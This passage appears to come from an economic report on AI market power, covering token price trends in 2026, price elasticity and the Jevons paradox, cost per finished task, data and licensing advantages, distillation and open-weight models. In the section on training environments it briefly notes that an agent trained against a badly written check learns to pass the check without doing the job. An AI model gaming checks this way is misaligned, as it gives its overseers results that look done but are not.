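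The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a standard measure of concentration, gives a rough idea of how many rivals matter. It adds up the squares of the sellers' percentage shares, so four equal firms score 2,500. For programming, health and marketing, Demirer and colleagues found scores between 3,000 and 5,000 on OpenRouter, about as concentrated as a market with two or three equal firms. Under the formula above, firms in such a market pass on 67% to 75% of a cost saving. Demirer and colleagues warn that these categories are not markets in the legal sense, and a developer that leads in programming today may not lead next quarter.

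### The Jevons paradox

In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines came to use it more efficiently. This pattern, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption, is called the Jevons paradox. If it holds for AI, halving the compute needed per token would increase total compute use, because people would buy more than twice as many tokens. Existing users would then fill all the chips that more efficient models freed, leaving none for newcomers to rent. If it does not hold, some of those chips would stay available.

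If sellers charge exactly what serving costs, reducing the compute needed per token raises total compute use only when the price elasticity of demand is above one. This elasticity is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Demirer and colleagues estimated it by comparing providers of the same open-weight model from day to day, and their two preferred estimates were 1.08 and 1.11. At 1.11, halving both the compute per token and the price would multiply the number of tokens by 2.16 and raise total compute use by 8%.

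The paper nevertheless treats its estimates as evidence against the paradox in the short run. A provider that cuts its price attracts customers from other providers of the same model, but this switching adds nothing to the market's total. The market's elasticity must therefore be smaller, and is probably below one. OpenRouter's software also automatically sends many requests to cheaper providers, so part of the measured response comes from its algorithm. At an elasticity of 0.5, halving both the compute per token and the price would raise the number of tokens by 41% and reduce total compute by 29%.

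These calculations assume that price equals cost, which is often untrue for AI. With nine sellers in the earlier example, halving the cost lowered the price by only 32%, so the elasticity would have to exceed about 1.8 for total compute to rise. In a price war, by contrast, sellers cut prices by giving up their margins, and each token still needs the same compute. If they halve their prices this way, total compute rises by 41% even at an elasticity of 0.5. A price war among developers can therefore raise the demand for chips, and with it the rent, while tokens get cheaper.

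Demirer and colleagues expect demand to respond more over longer periods, since firms need time to find uses for AI. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly use of OpenRouter grew nearly 68-fold, from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. But the average price on OpenRouter stayed flat for most of that time, so falling prices can't explain all of this growth. The platform was gaining customers, and the use of agents was spreading.

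In November 2026 the number of paid tokens rose by 79% in a month while their average price fell by 39%, according to EconoTimes, which does not name the source of its data. Spending rose by 8%. It would be a mistake to infer a price elasticity of about 1.2 from these changes, because demand was also growing for other reasons. Much of the growth was in two cheap Chinese models, Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, so the average price fell partly because customers' choices changed.

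### How much of the fall comes from hardware

asator, in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, quotes the journal version on three causes of the price collapse. Developers learned to get the same ability from models with fewer parameters, which need less compute per request. Hardware and the software that runs models also improved, and sellers competed harder.

By a rough calculation, better or cheaper chips directly explain little of the 1,000-fold fall in token prices. Chips usually deliver 30% more compute per dollar each year, or 1.7 times as much after two years, and the one-year rent on an H100 fell by a similar factor, 1.8, between 2023 and October 2025. Dividing 1,000 by 1.8 leaves a fall of more than 550-fold for everything else. The price of a token halved about ten times, and cheaper chips account for less than one of those halvings.

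The build-out may still have contributed more than this suggests. Smaller models and faster software come out of experiments, which use much of developers' compute. Many small models are also trained on the output of large ones, which themselves take compute to train. Nobody has worked out how much of the software progress would have happened with fewer chips, and it could be most of it or very little.

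Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, attributes even less of the fall in prices to hardware. Du combined 62 published prices from 2020 to 2026 with a snapshot of 318 models on OpenRouter, sorted the models into three tiers and fitted a curve to each tier's prices. Du then compared each curve's half-life, the time it takes to fall by half, with Moore's law, under which the cost of computing halves about every two years.

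| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Half-life in years | Share of the variation the curve explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | under $0.50 | 1.10 | 19% |
| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 | 31% |
| Flagship | over $5 | 3.59 | 3% |

Du concludes that prices for cheap models fall faster than Moore's law, while flagship prices follow almost no trend. But sorting models by price almost guarantees something like this result. A model that costs less than $5 no longer counts as a flagship, so flagship prices can never fall below $5, however good cheaper models become. Du also applies the price limits inconsistently. The example of a falling mid-tier price starts with GPT-4 at $30, which is a flagship by the paper's own definition. Moving it and other expensive early models into the mid tier makes that tier's decline steeper. The curves also fit the data poorly, even where the tiers are sound.

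The three half-lives are also much longer than the ten weeks implied by Demirer and colleagues' figures. This is because Du tracks what a given kind of model costs, while Demirer and colleagues track the cheapest way to get a given ability. Demirer and colleagues' measure is more useful for judging whether a clinic can afford last year's quality, and Du's is closer to what a firm pays if it always buys the latest small model.

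Du attributes 103.7% of the fall in costs to better software and model design and −0.9% to hardware, which would mean that better chips made tokens slightly more expensive. The paper gives no table or method for the split. The software figure is a residual, so it includes everything the calculation doesn't measure separately. If Du worked from prices, as in the rest of the paper, a developer that accepted a smaller profit would appear to have become more productive. The claim that software matters more than chips agrees with the rough calculation above, but the −0.9% is too poorly supported to use.

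Du also estimates that models that cost 1% more to train have prices 0.43% higher, and interprets this as partial pass-through of training costs. The estimate uses only 18 models, and it drops to 0.13% when Du compares models from the same company, which leaves 12 models. Models that cost more to train also tend to be better, so customers would pay more for them regardless of the training cost. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of how prices would change if compute became cheaper.

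Du has more convincing evidence about rivalry. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, at $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI was charging $15 for the comparable o1. Du argues that OpenAI's price must therefore have reflected market power, though DeepSeek's model may also have been cheaper to run. Du also finds that prices began to fall faster in May 2024, when DeepSeek and OpenAI both released cheaper models. Du chose that date because it gave the strongest result of the dates tested, which makes the statistical test look more decisive than it is.

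Du estimates that the market's HHI fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, and describes this as a move from high to moderate concentration. Older American merger guidelines set the line between the two at 2,500, but the agencies lowered it to 1,800 in 2023, and by that standard the market was still highly concentrated in 2026. Du also had no sales data and estimated market shares from other information. The direction of change is plausible, since OpenAI's early lead shrank, but the paper's suggestion that competition authorities can wait depends partly on the outdated threshold.

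### Why prices rose and then fell in 2026

Token prices did not fall steadily. In April 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice the price of its predecessor. Google also raised prices. Tunguz (2026), in *The Unsustainable Subsidy*, reported that Google's prices were tripling each year and suggested that OpenAI had been subsidising its flagship model before its price rose again. Developers were short of chips at the time, which is a good explanation for both increases. But a better model can also sell for more even without a chip shortage, and the two effects can't be separated in GPT-5.5's price.

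Prices then fell quickly. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) compiles the announcements. The table shows two of OpenAI's product lines, Luna for cheap high-volume work and Sol for harder tasks.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 |
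| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 |

In three months the input price of a Luna model fell by 90%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* (2026) attributes the July cut to efficiency, citing the 20% saving in serving costs that Friar described and experiments that made token generation over 15% more efficient. If Luna's launch price of $1 only just covered its cost, a 20% saving would have justified a price of 80 cents. Even if the 15% came on top of that, the price would have been about 70 cents, but OpenAI charged 20 cents. The rest of the cut must have come from other savings, a large margin in the launch price or selling at a loss, and OpenAI has not published the figures needed to tell which.

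Rivalry explains the timing better. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that OpenAI waited three weeks to cut its price, whereas developers often wait months, and that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had increased the pressure on it. Woolf points out that, on OpenAI's chart of quality against cost, Luna at its old price would have compared poorly with DeepSeek V4 Pro. In August Anthropic made a temporary discount on Sonnet 5, its mid-range model, permanent. On 22 September it released the cheaper Opus 5.5, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna. By November, OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's small models all cost $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output on short requests. Such a steep fall to such low prices looks more like a price war than firms following one another without much competition, though identical prices could mean either.

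Price lists do not show what customers pay on average, because customers also switch models. Ramp, a company that handles other businesses' spending, tracks the effective price its American customers pay per million tokens. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that this price fell 41% from March to early September, from $1.15 to $0.68. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that frontier models' share of use on Ramp's platform fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, attributes the lower effective price to both price cuts and customers' moves to cheaper models. Some companies had begun to steer their staff away from the most expensive models by default.

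In Ramp's data, OpenAI's effective price fell 38% between the start of August and early September, to 48 cents, while Anthropic's fell 22%, to 90 cents. Kharazian thinks Anthropic has some pricing power but is gradually losing it. Only 3.6% of businesses on the platform used open-source or Chinese models, which seems to count against the idea that those models forced the cuts. But few customers may have switched to them because developers cut prices to keep those customers.

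Phillips (2026) pointed out in *The AI boom has a new complication* that no index covers the whole market. YipitData, which sells business data, found that the average price on OpenRouter fell by about 15% in the first three months of 2026, just as Ramp's measure was reaching its peak. Businesses on Ramp took longer to switch than OpenRouter's customers, who tend to look for the cheapest suitable model.

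Google went against the trend by introducing Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon at $2 for input and $10 for output, though it announced that both prices would double on 1 December. Google designs its own chips, so rising rents did not directly increase its costs, but they did raise what it could earn by renting out spare capacity. Setting the date in advance suggests that the lower price was an introductory offer to win customers. Anthropic had planned the same thing with Sonnet 5 but then kept the lower price. Whether Google can hold the higher price will help show how easily customers switch.

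Hardware supply does not explain the price cuts in the second half of 2026, at least not by lowering rents. According to EconoTimes, neoclouds and other smaller providers charged 6.7% more to rent an H100 in November than a month earlier, and 10.9% more for a B200. Phillips concludes that sellers of AI are losing more and more money. That may be true of some, but the two price trends alone can't prove it, because rents are priced per chip-hour and AI services per token. If rents rise by 38% while better software and smaller models triple the tokens a chip produces per hour, the cost of a token still falls by 54%. Large developers also pay rents that they agreed to years earlier. Small inference providers are probably in the most difficult position, because they rent at current prices and compete to sell the same open-weight models.

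The evidence is consistent with software having made most of the price cuts possible and competition having forced developers to pass on the savings. New capacity may also have helped, since a developer with no spare chips has little reason to cut prices to attract customers. The 2026 figures don't show how large that effect was, but they do show that tokens can become much cheaper for customers in a year when compute becomes more expensive to rent.

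### Price per token and cost per finished task

Customers buy tokens to complete tasks, and models differ greatly in how many tokens they need. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), an analysts' note for investors, calculates the cost of a completed task by adding the cost of the input and output tokens and multiplying the total by the expected number of attempts. If each attempt has the same chance of success, the expected number is one divided by that chance.

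Suppose a company wants AI to fix a software bug. A cheap model costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, uses a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens per attempt, and succeeds a quarter of the time. Each attempt costs 15 cents, and the company needs four on average, so a successful fix costs 60 cents. A stronger model costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, uses half as many tokens, and succeeds three-quarters of the time. It costs $3 per attempt and $4 per successful fix, nearly seven times as much. But if an engineer spends $5 worth of time checking each attempt, the total per fix is $20.60 with the cheap model and $10.67 with the strong one. The cheap model is still much cheaper for jobs it nearly always gets right, such as short summaries.

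The same is true of real models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes the cost of running its full set of tests on each model, and Willison reproduced the figures in October. Opus 5.5 cost less than half as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but testing it cost $8,708, against $5,324 for Astra. Both ran at their highest effort settings, where models reason for longest. In November, Meta's Muse Ember at its second-highest setting and Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 at its highest had nearly the same test scores and the same basic token prices, but Ember cost 12 cents per task and Haiku 25 cents.

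A developer can also change the cost without changing the price per token. With Sonnet 5, Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Willison found that it split an English document into 42% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6's tokenizer did, but a Chinese document into almost the same number. Sonnet 5's launch discount cut the input price by a third, from $3 to $2, but the extra tokens reduced the saving on the English document to about 5%.

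Coding agents complicate the comparison further because an agent sends its whole conversation to the model again at every step, and developers charge much less for text the model has recently processed. Woolf estimates that these repeated tokens, known as cache reads, make up 96% to 99% of all tokens in coding. In September, Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 and cut the price of cache reads from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens, leaving its other prices unchanged. Woolf calculates that this made the model 70% to 75% cheaper to use, but that seems too high. If 97% of tokens are cache reads, 2% are new input and 1% are output, a million tokens would have cost $1.67 with Fable 5 and $0.94 with Fable 5.1, a fall of 44%. When Artificial Analysis tested Gemini 4 Argon, cache reads were only 11% of the bill.

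Cost per task has also fallen where the token price stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same launch price as GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Sol did better on a test of genomics work while using fewer tokens. OpenAI also estimates that Luna, after the July price cut, could match models that were among the best a year earlier at about 6% of their cost per task. OpenAI chose both comparisons, but OpenRouter's price data also show a decline.

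Total bills can still rise, because lower prices make larger tasks worth trying. According to Willison, Uber spent its 2026 AI budget in four months and then limited employees to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool. Individuals can pay much less for the same usage. Willison pays OpenAI and Anthropic $100 a month each for subscriptions, and uses about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from each at API prices. Companies the size of Uber can no longer buy those plans. The discount widens access to AI services for people working on their own, but only as long as the two developers choose to offer it.

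## Data, customers and other advantages that compute does not buy

A newcomer that could rent as many chips as OpenAI uses, on one fast network and at OpenAI's price, would still lack other things that go into a good model and a successful product. *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026) lists data and expertise alongside compute as the inputs of AI, and treats market power as an intrinsic feature of the technology. Much of the debate has been about data. A data-access moat is an advantage that comes from having data that rivals cannot obtain, however much compute they can afford.

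### Data from a firm's own products

Developers first train a language model on trillions of tokens of ordinary text, most of which anyone could once collect from the web. Some companies also have data that never appeared on the web. Google has the searches people type, the results they click and all of YouTube. Meta has posts and pictures from Facebook and Instagram, and SpaceXAI has the posts on X. Such data can teach a model how people phrase what they want, what they do after a bad answer, and how things move and sound in video.

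The best measurements of a data advantage come from web search. In August 2024 the American judge Amit Mehta found that Google received nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals combined, and that 13 months of its user data equalled more than 17 years of data from Microsoft's Bing. This matters for AI because a chatbot needs a search engine to answer questions about recent news.

It is much less clear that product data makes a language model better in general. Google had more of it than anyone, and its researchers invented the design that today's language models use, yet Korinek and Vipra recount that the rise of these models surprised the company. OpenAI took the lead without a search engine or a social network. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, argues that the harm is easy to miss when regulators study one market at a time, because the large firms are building AI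 into search, advertising, social platforms and office software at the same time. This argument is more convincing about the advantage Google may gain from its products than about any it has had so far.

### Feedback from users and agents

Some useful data does not exist until people use a product. When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the company that makes the agent can record the request, each step the agent took, whether the tests passed and whether the programmer kept the change. It can then train the next version to make more changes like the ones people kept. The startup behind Cursor, an AI code editor, reported in September 2025 that its autocomplete model handled over 400 million requests a day. After training on which suggestions users accepted, a new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often.

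The firms with the most users collect the most feedback of this kind. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Public websites contain very few complete records of such work.

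However, OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' data by default, so much of their feedback comes from consumers. Anthropic also avoided training on consumers' chats until August 2025, when it began asking users to allow it. This suggests that it thought the data was worth some damage to its reputation for privacy.

The default for business data also gives small firms an advantage of their own. When a clinic corrects a summary of a hospital letter, the company that sells the summarising software sees the correction, but the developer of the underlying model usually doesn't. A general model would lack those corrections even if it were trained with far more compute.

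### When data from use compounds a lead

A product that improves with use attracts more users, who supply more data. In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2020) call this cycle data-enabled learning and ask when it protects an incumbent. They distinguish learning across users, as when every driver's phone improves the traffic forecasts in Google Maps, from learning within one user, as when a smart thermostat learns its owner's habits. Learning across users makes the product better for new customers, while learning within one user only makes that customer less willing to leave.

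In their model, two firms compete on price in every period and can sell below cost to win customers whose data will improve the product later. In the basic version, the winner is the firm whose product would give customers more value over the whole future, with later years counting for less. An entrant with less data can therefore win if it has more to gain from future data or starts with a better product.

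A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the speed of learning. An incumbent's product is worth $14 a year to each customer, including $4 from what the firm has learned from use. A newcomer's product is worth $10 a year, and it would gain the same $4 in equal yearly steps if the newcomer had the customers. Value in each year counts 10% less than value in the year before.

| Years the newcomer needs to learn everything | Average yearly value of its product | Extra starting value it needs to win |
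|---|---|---|
| 1 | $13.60 | $0.40 |
| 4 | $13.10 | $0.90 |
| 20 | $11.58 | $2.42 |

A newcomer can win with a slightly better model if most of the learning comes early, but it needs a much better one if learning continues for twenty years. Cheap compute could supply that better model, but the incumbent can buy it too, and if both products improve by the same amount, the last column does not change. The newcomer also has to get through the early years. In the four-year case, its product starts out worth about $3.10 less than the incumbent's, even with the extra 90 cents, so it has to charge that much less. The economic model assumes it can fund this discount.

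Hagiu and Wright explain in *Is knowledge power?* why many data advantages are weaker than they look. Rivals can sometimes copy an improvement without the data behind it, or buy similar data elsewhere. Large archives may also be irrelevant. The founder of x.ai, a startup (unrelated to Elon Musk's xAI) that sold an AI assistant for scheduling meetings, argued that Google's stores of email and calendars gave it no advantage because they contained no negotiations between a software agent and a person.

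Data keeps its value longer when rare cases matter. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 50-step job without a mistake about 61% of the time, while one that is right 99.9% of the time will do so about 95% of the time. That improvement may take far more data than all the earlier progress, and it can determine whether anyone trusts the agent with work such as payroll. By this reasoning, feedback from agents should be a more durable advantage than feedback from chats.

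Customers' expectations can also protect a leading product. If a product improves with data from all its customers and also adapts to each one, people want to join the service they expect others to join, because switching later will be hard. ChatGPT, which remembers details from a user's past conversations, has both properties.

Gans (2024), in *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence*, gives most weight to whether firms can buy data from each other. Many developers can train on the same data, so an incumbent could sell a copy and keep its own, but it may prefer not to because the buyer would become a stronger rival. Gans expects market power to fade where firms trade data and to last where they don't. *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence (Gans, 2024/2026)*, a summary on progress.org, adds that a firm that collects data, trains models and sells the results may gain at each stage from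 the others, and that a rival may have to enter all of them at once. Gans leaves this complication open.

Developers can also influence how much their rivals learn. Xu et al. (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, model a leader choosing how openly to release its model. Openness helps the entrant learn, but it also increases use of the leader's model, which strengthens the leader later. In their analysis, the leader holds back most when this feedback from use is moderate, and can be more open when it is very strong.

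All of this is theory, with little measurement behind it. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group sceptical of antitrust intervention, rightly points out that economic studies of data network effects are scarce. Hagiu and Wright cite Schaefer and colleagues (2018), who found that search results improve with more data on earlier searches, but nobody has published a comparable estimate for AI agents.

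### Licences and blocked crawlers

As developers used up public text, they turned to data they had to pay for. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) puts the largest deals at hundreds of millions of dollars. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with the publisher News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Reuters put Google's agreement with the discussion site Reddit at about $60 million a year. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year.

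A newcomer that signed all three at those prices would pay roughly $130 million a year. That is about 0.3% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, and more than the image-model startup Krea had raised in total. Like the cost of training, this expense weighs most on firms with few customers. Martens (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence is creating fundamental challenges*, makes this point about copyright fees in general and thinks they make affordable data even scarcer.

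A Mercatus Center paper, *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, concludes instead that thriving data markets currently keep data from being a barrier. By Gans's reasoning, such markets should help entrants, but a market can thrive even when only a few buyers can afford its prices.

Websites have also begun to refuse crawlers, the programs that copy pages in bulk. Site owners state which pages crawlers may copy in a file called robots.txt, which crawlers can ignore. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that within a year, robots.txt restrictions had grown to cover about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web text, and over 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites and testing a system for charging crawlers by the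 page.

These blocks affect Google less than other developers, because few sites will turn away its ordinary crawler and vanish from its search results. Cloudflare reported in January 2026 that over two months this crawler had reached nearly twice as many distinct pages as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, and more than three times as many as Bing's. Cloudflare has an interest in the dispute because it sells tools for controlling crawlers, but it is also one of the few companies that can measure their activity. At the time, a site could ask Google not to train Gemini on its pages but could not keep them out of the AI answers in Google's search without harming its place in search.

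Old text is still easy to get. Common Crawl, a non-profit, gives away copies of the web going back more than a decade, and the company Hugging Face has cleaned part of this archive and released it as a free collection of about 15 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on about the same amount. A newcomer can therefore teach a model general knowledge and good prose for almost nothing beyond the cost of compute. The newcomer will struggle to get this year's journalism and specialist writing, but that hardly matters for many products, such as one that summarises hospital letters.

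### Expert data and training environments

In 2025 developers began spending heavily on commissioning new data. They pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write difficult questions with model answers, and they pay for training environments, which are simulated workplaces where agents practise tasks. An environment might contain a copy of an accounting program, an instruction to find the error in a set of accounts, and an automatic check of the result. The agent tries the task thousands of times, and training reinforces whatever passed the check.

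Mercor, one of the companies that recruits the experts, was paying more than 30,000 contractors a total of over $1.5 million a day in October 2025, or about $550 million a year. TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a single year. These suppliers will sell to anyone, but The Information reported, citing company documents, that Mercor's fast growth relied on the biggest AI companies. Developers generally keep the environments they commission to themselves, so a newcomer would have to pay for its own.

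A data supplier can also become tied to a competitor. When Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI in June 2025, Google and OpenAI moved their work elsewhere, presumably because they did not want a rival to know what they were teaching their models.

Cheaper chips do not make experts' time cheaper. But a capable model can write the practice tasks and checks that make up a training environment, and then most of the environment's cost is compute. How far this can go is uncertain, because an agent trained on a badly written check learns to pass it without doing the job. Training needs also change quickly. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* observes that the importance of good environments was not clear in advance. Such a surprise makes everyone's existing data somewhat less useful, though firms with money to spend will usually replace theirs first.

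### What DeepSeek and other late entrants had

DeepSeek's success suggests that data from customers is not essential, since such data played almost no part in building its models. The company grew out of a Chinese hedge fund and had few users before 2025. It reported that the final training run of V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour, though that leaves out the experiments, the staff and the fund's earlier purchases of chips. To make R1, it trained V3 to reason with mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. An experimental version learned to reason without any worked solutions written by people.

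DeepSeek and its peers probably had help from the leaders' models. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and the AI Now Institute notes a widespread belief that DeepSeek built on OpenAI's o1 in this way. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with all three and favours tighter controls on chip exports to China, so it had reasons to publicise the matter.

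Distillation is cheap enough to weaken the advantage that much expensive data gives a leader. If each of the 16 million exchanges returned 5,000 tokens at $15 per million, they would have cost $1.2 million in total. The answers contain some of what the leader learned from its experts and users. But distillation works only while there is a leader to copy, and it is better for catching up than for overtaking. R1's training on checkable problems depends less on a leader, at least in fields where a program can verify the answers.

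Other late entrants had more help. xAI had Elon Musk's money and a close relationship with X. Meta came late to language models and, according to Korinek and Vipra, had to give its first Llama models away to matter at all. All of these firms closed most of the gap in model quality but were much less successful at winning customers. OpenAI kept a large lead in users and revenue after other developers had matched GPT-4. The evidence therefore fits a steep early learning curve for models, and suggests that advantages in the market for finished products are harder to replicate.

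### Default placement

Most people use the software already in front of them. Microsoft can add its Copilot assistant to Word, Google can put Gemini's answers above its search results, and Meta can put an assistant inside WhatsApp. Google reported that its AI answers in search had over two billion monthly users by July 2025, far more than a startup could reach by advertising.

The AI Now Institute thinks that cheap models strengthen firms that already have widely used products. In January 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors, Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17% in a day, while those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. Investors seem to have reasoned that if anyone can make a good model, the profits go to whoever controls access to customers. One day's share prices are weak evidence, but the reasoning holds up. A firm with a billion users can add a model to its product if running it costs a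 tenth of a cent per person, but it may not be able to if it costs a dollar.

The institute also overstates its case when it describes Google's position in search as an "unbeatable advantage". ChatGPT passed a billion users with no operating system or office suite behind it. Microsoft said in January 2026 that business customers had paid extra for Copilot on 15 million of their 450 million office software seats, or about 3%. Default placement gets people to try a product, but they may still find it inadequate.

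Established suppliers also have an advantage in winning placement in other companies' products. In January 2026 Apple chose Gemini to power a new version of Siri, and Bloomberg had reported that Apple would pay Google about $1 billion a year. Apple needed a supplier that could reliably serve hundreds of millions of devices, which ruled out nearly every newcomer. The records from Microsoft's cloud suggest that habit also works against newcomers inside companies.

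### Researchers

Relatively few people have trained a frontier model, so they can demand high pay. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A firm with a larger training budget can justify paying more for the same person, because an idea that makes training 5% more efficient saves $5 million on a $100 million run and $500 million on a $10 billion run.

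Yet researchers can leave, and they take much of what they know with them. Former OpenAI staff started Anthropic. In July 2025 Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion before it had a product. It could use most of that money only to buy compute and hire more researchers. Founders like these can raise money for chips on the strength of their reputations. Some of Thinking Machines' founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026, so incumbents can also win researchers back.

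### Terms that forbid training on outputs

OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic and Google have similar rules. OpenAI also hides its models' full reasoning, and it cited competitive advantage as one reason when it introduced o1 in 2024. That reasoning is what a developer training a rival model on OpenAI's output would most want to copy.

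Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes terms of service as private governance, because a contract nobody can negotiate may decide what research people can do or whether they keep an account. He sees the greatest danger where a service is important, hard to replace and opaque, and offers no effective review. The ban on competing models meets several of these conditions for a startup. It is unclear whether the company with the hospital letters could train its own small summariser on a frontier model's summaries. If the developer sells a summarising product, its lawyers might call the small model a competitor, and the company could lose its account while the question was being settled.

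The ban is hard to enforce against a determined copier abroad. It works best against law-abiding startups in the developer's own country, the newcomers that supporters of the build-out usually have in mind.

### Models that outsiders cannot buy

Companies can use a model only if its developer makes it available to them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, to a group of large technology and financial companies and some 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It did not put the model on general sale, because attackers could have used it too. The safety argument was strong, but Anthropic still decided which companies could defend themselves with the best tool.

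Developers also use new models before anyone else can. OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures on this. Its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) valued the median researcher's daily use of coding agents in mid-August at more than $600 at API prices, and the 90th percentile at more than $7,000. The November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, put the October median at $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This fourfold rise in about two months is consistent with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that use among the top researchers reached $23,000 a day.

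At $2,400 a day, 240 working days cost $576,000 per researcher. A startup equipping 20 researchers to the same standard would pay about $11.5 million a year. OpenAI pays less because it bears the cost of running the models, not the list price. Mink, who writes for The Rundown AI, says this combination of early access and large budgets may be an advantage, but cautions that its size is hard to measure.

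The spending seems to bring some benefit. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months with frontier agents. Researchers credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

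METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. If a leader one year ahead moved at that speed while its rival kept to the old pace, its lead would grow to 1.9 years in twelve months. But the rival would speed up too, because it can buy the leader's released agents. The lead then depends on how much better the unreleased models are than the released ones, and on who can afford to run more of them.

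### How cheaper compute changes each advantage

When an input gets cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it and less of whatever it can replace. This suggests that cheaper compute will strengthen some of the incumbents' advantages and weaken others.

| Advantage | Likely effect of cheaper compute | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| General training text | Shrinks | Models can write and filter text for training |
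| Feedback from users | Grows for firms with many users | Cheap tokens bring more and longer use |
| Licensed and blocked material | Grows | Compute cannot produce this week's reporting |
| Expert data and environments | Shrinks in part | Agents can write tasks and checks |
| Default placement | Grows | Owners can afford to give AI to everyone |
| Researchers | Grows, at least for now | Each one can run more experiments |
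| Bans on training on outputs | Shrinks | Copying takes fewer dollars, and detection is no easier |
| Models kept for internal use | Grows | Developers can run more agents on their own research |

If agents come to supply research ideas as well as code, a newcomer with ample compute could do without many of the researchers it cannot hire. But it would need agents as good as the leading developers' own, which those developers keep in-house longest. OpenAI expects compute to matter more to research as other bottlenecks shrink, which would favour the firms with the most compute.

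Of these advantages, feedback is the most likely to differ between markets. In general chat and coding, cheaper tokens mostly add to the feedback the largest developers already have. A business with its own customers in a narrow field gains from cheaper compute because it can afford to train on records it already holds. For example, a few hundred thousand corrected hospital letters are of little use to a company that can't pay to adapt a model, but they become more valuable as the price of doing so falls.

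## Open-weight models on rented chips

Few companies can afford to train a good model from scratch, so a company that wants to adapt a model to its own corrected letters usually starts with one that somebody else has trained and released. This is the most direct way for cheaper compute to give outsiders control over AI, because the model is free and most of the remaining expense is chips.

### What a downloaded copy gives its user

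Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes a range of openness, from models that nobody outside the developer can obtain to models released with their weights, training data and code. Most "open" models fall in between. Anyone may download, use and modify their weights, or parameters, but the developer does not disclose exactly how it produced them. To run one, a user copies the files from a site such as Hugging Face onto rented machines, loads them with free serving software, and sends requests to those machines instead of to a developer's API.

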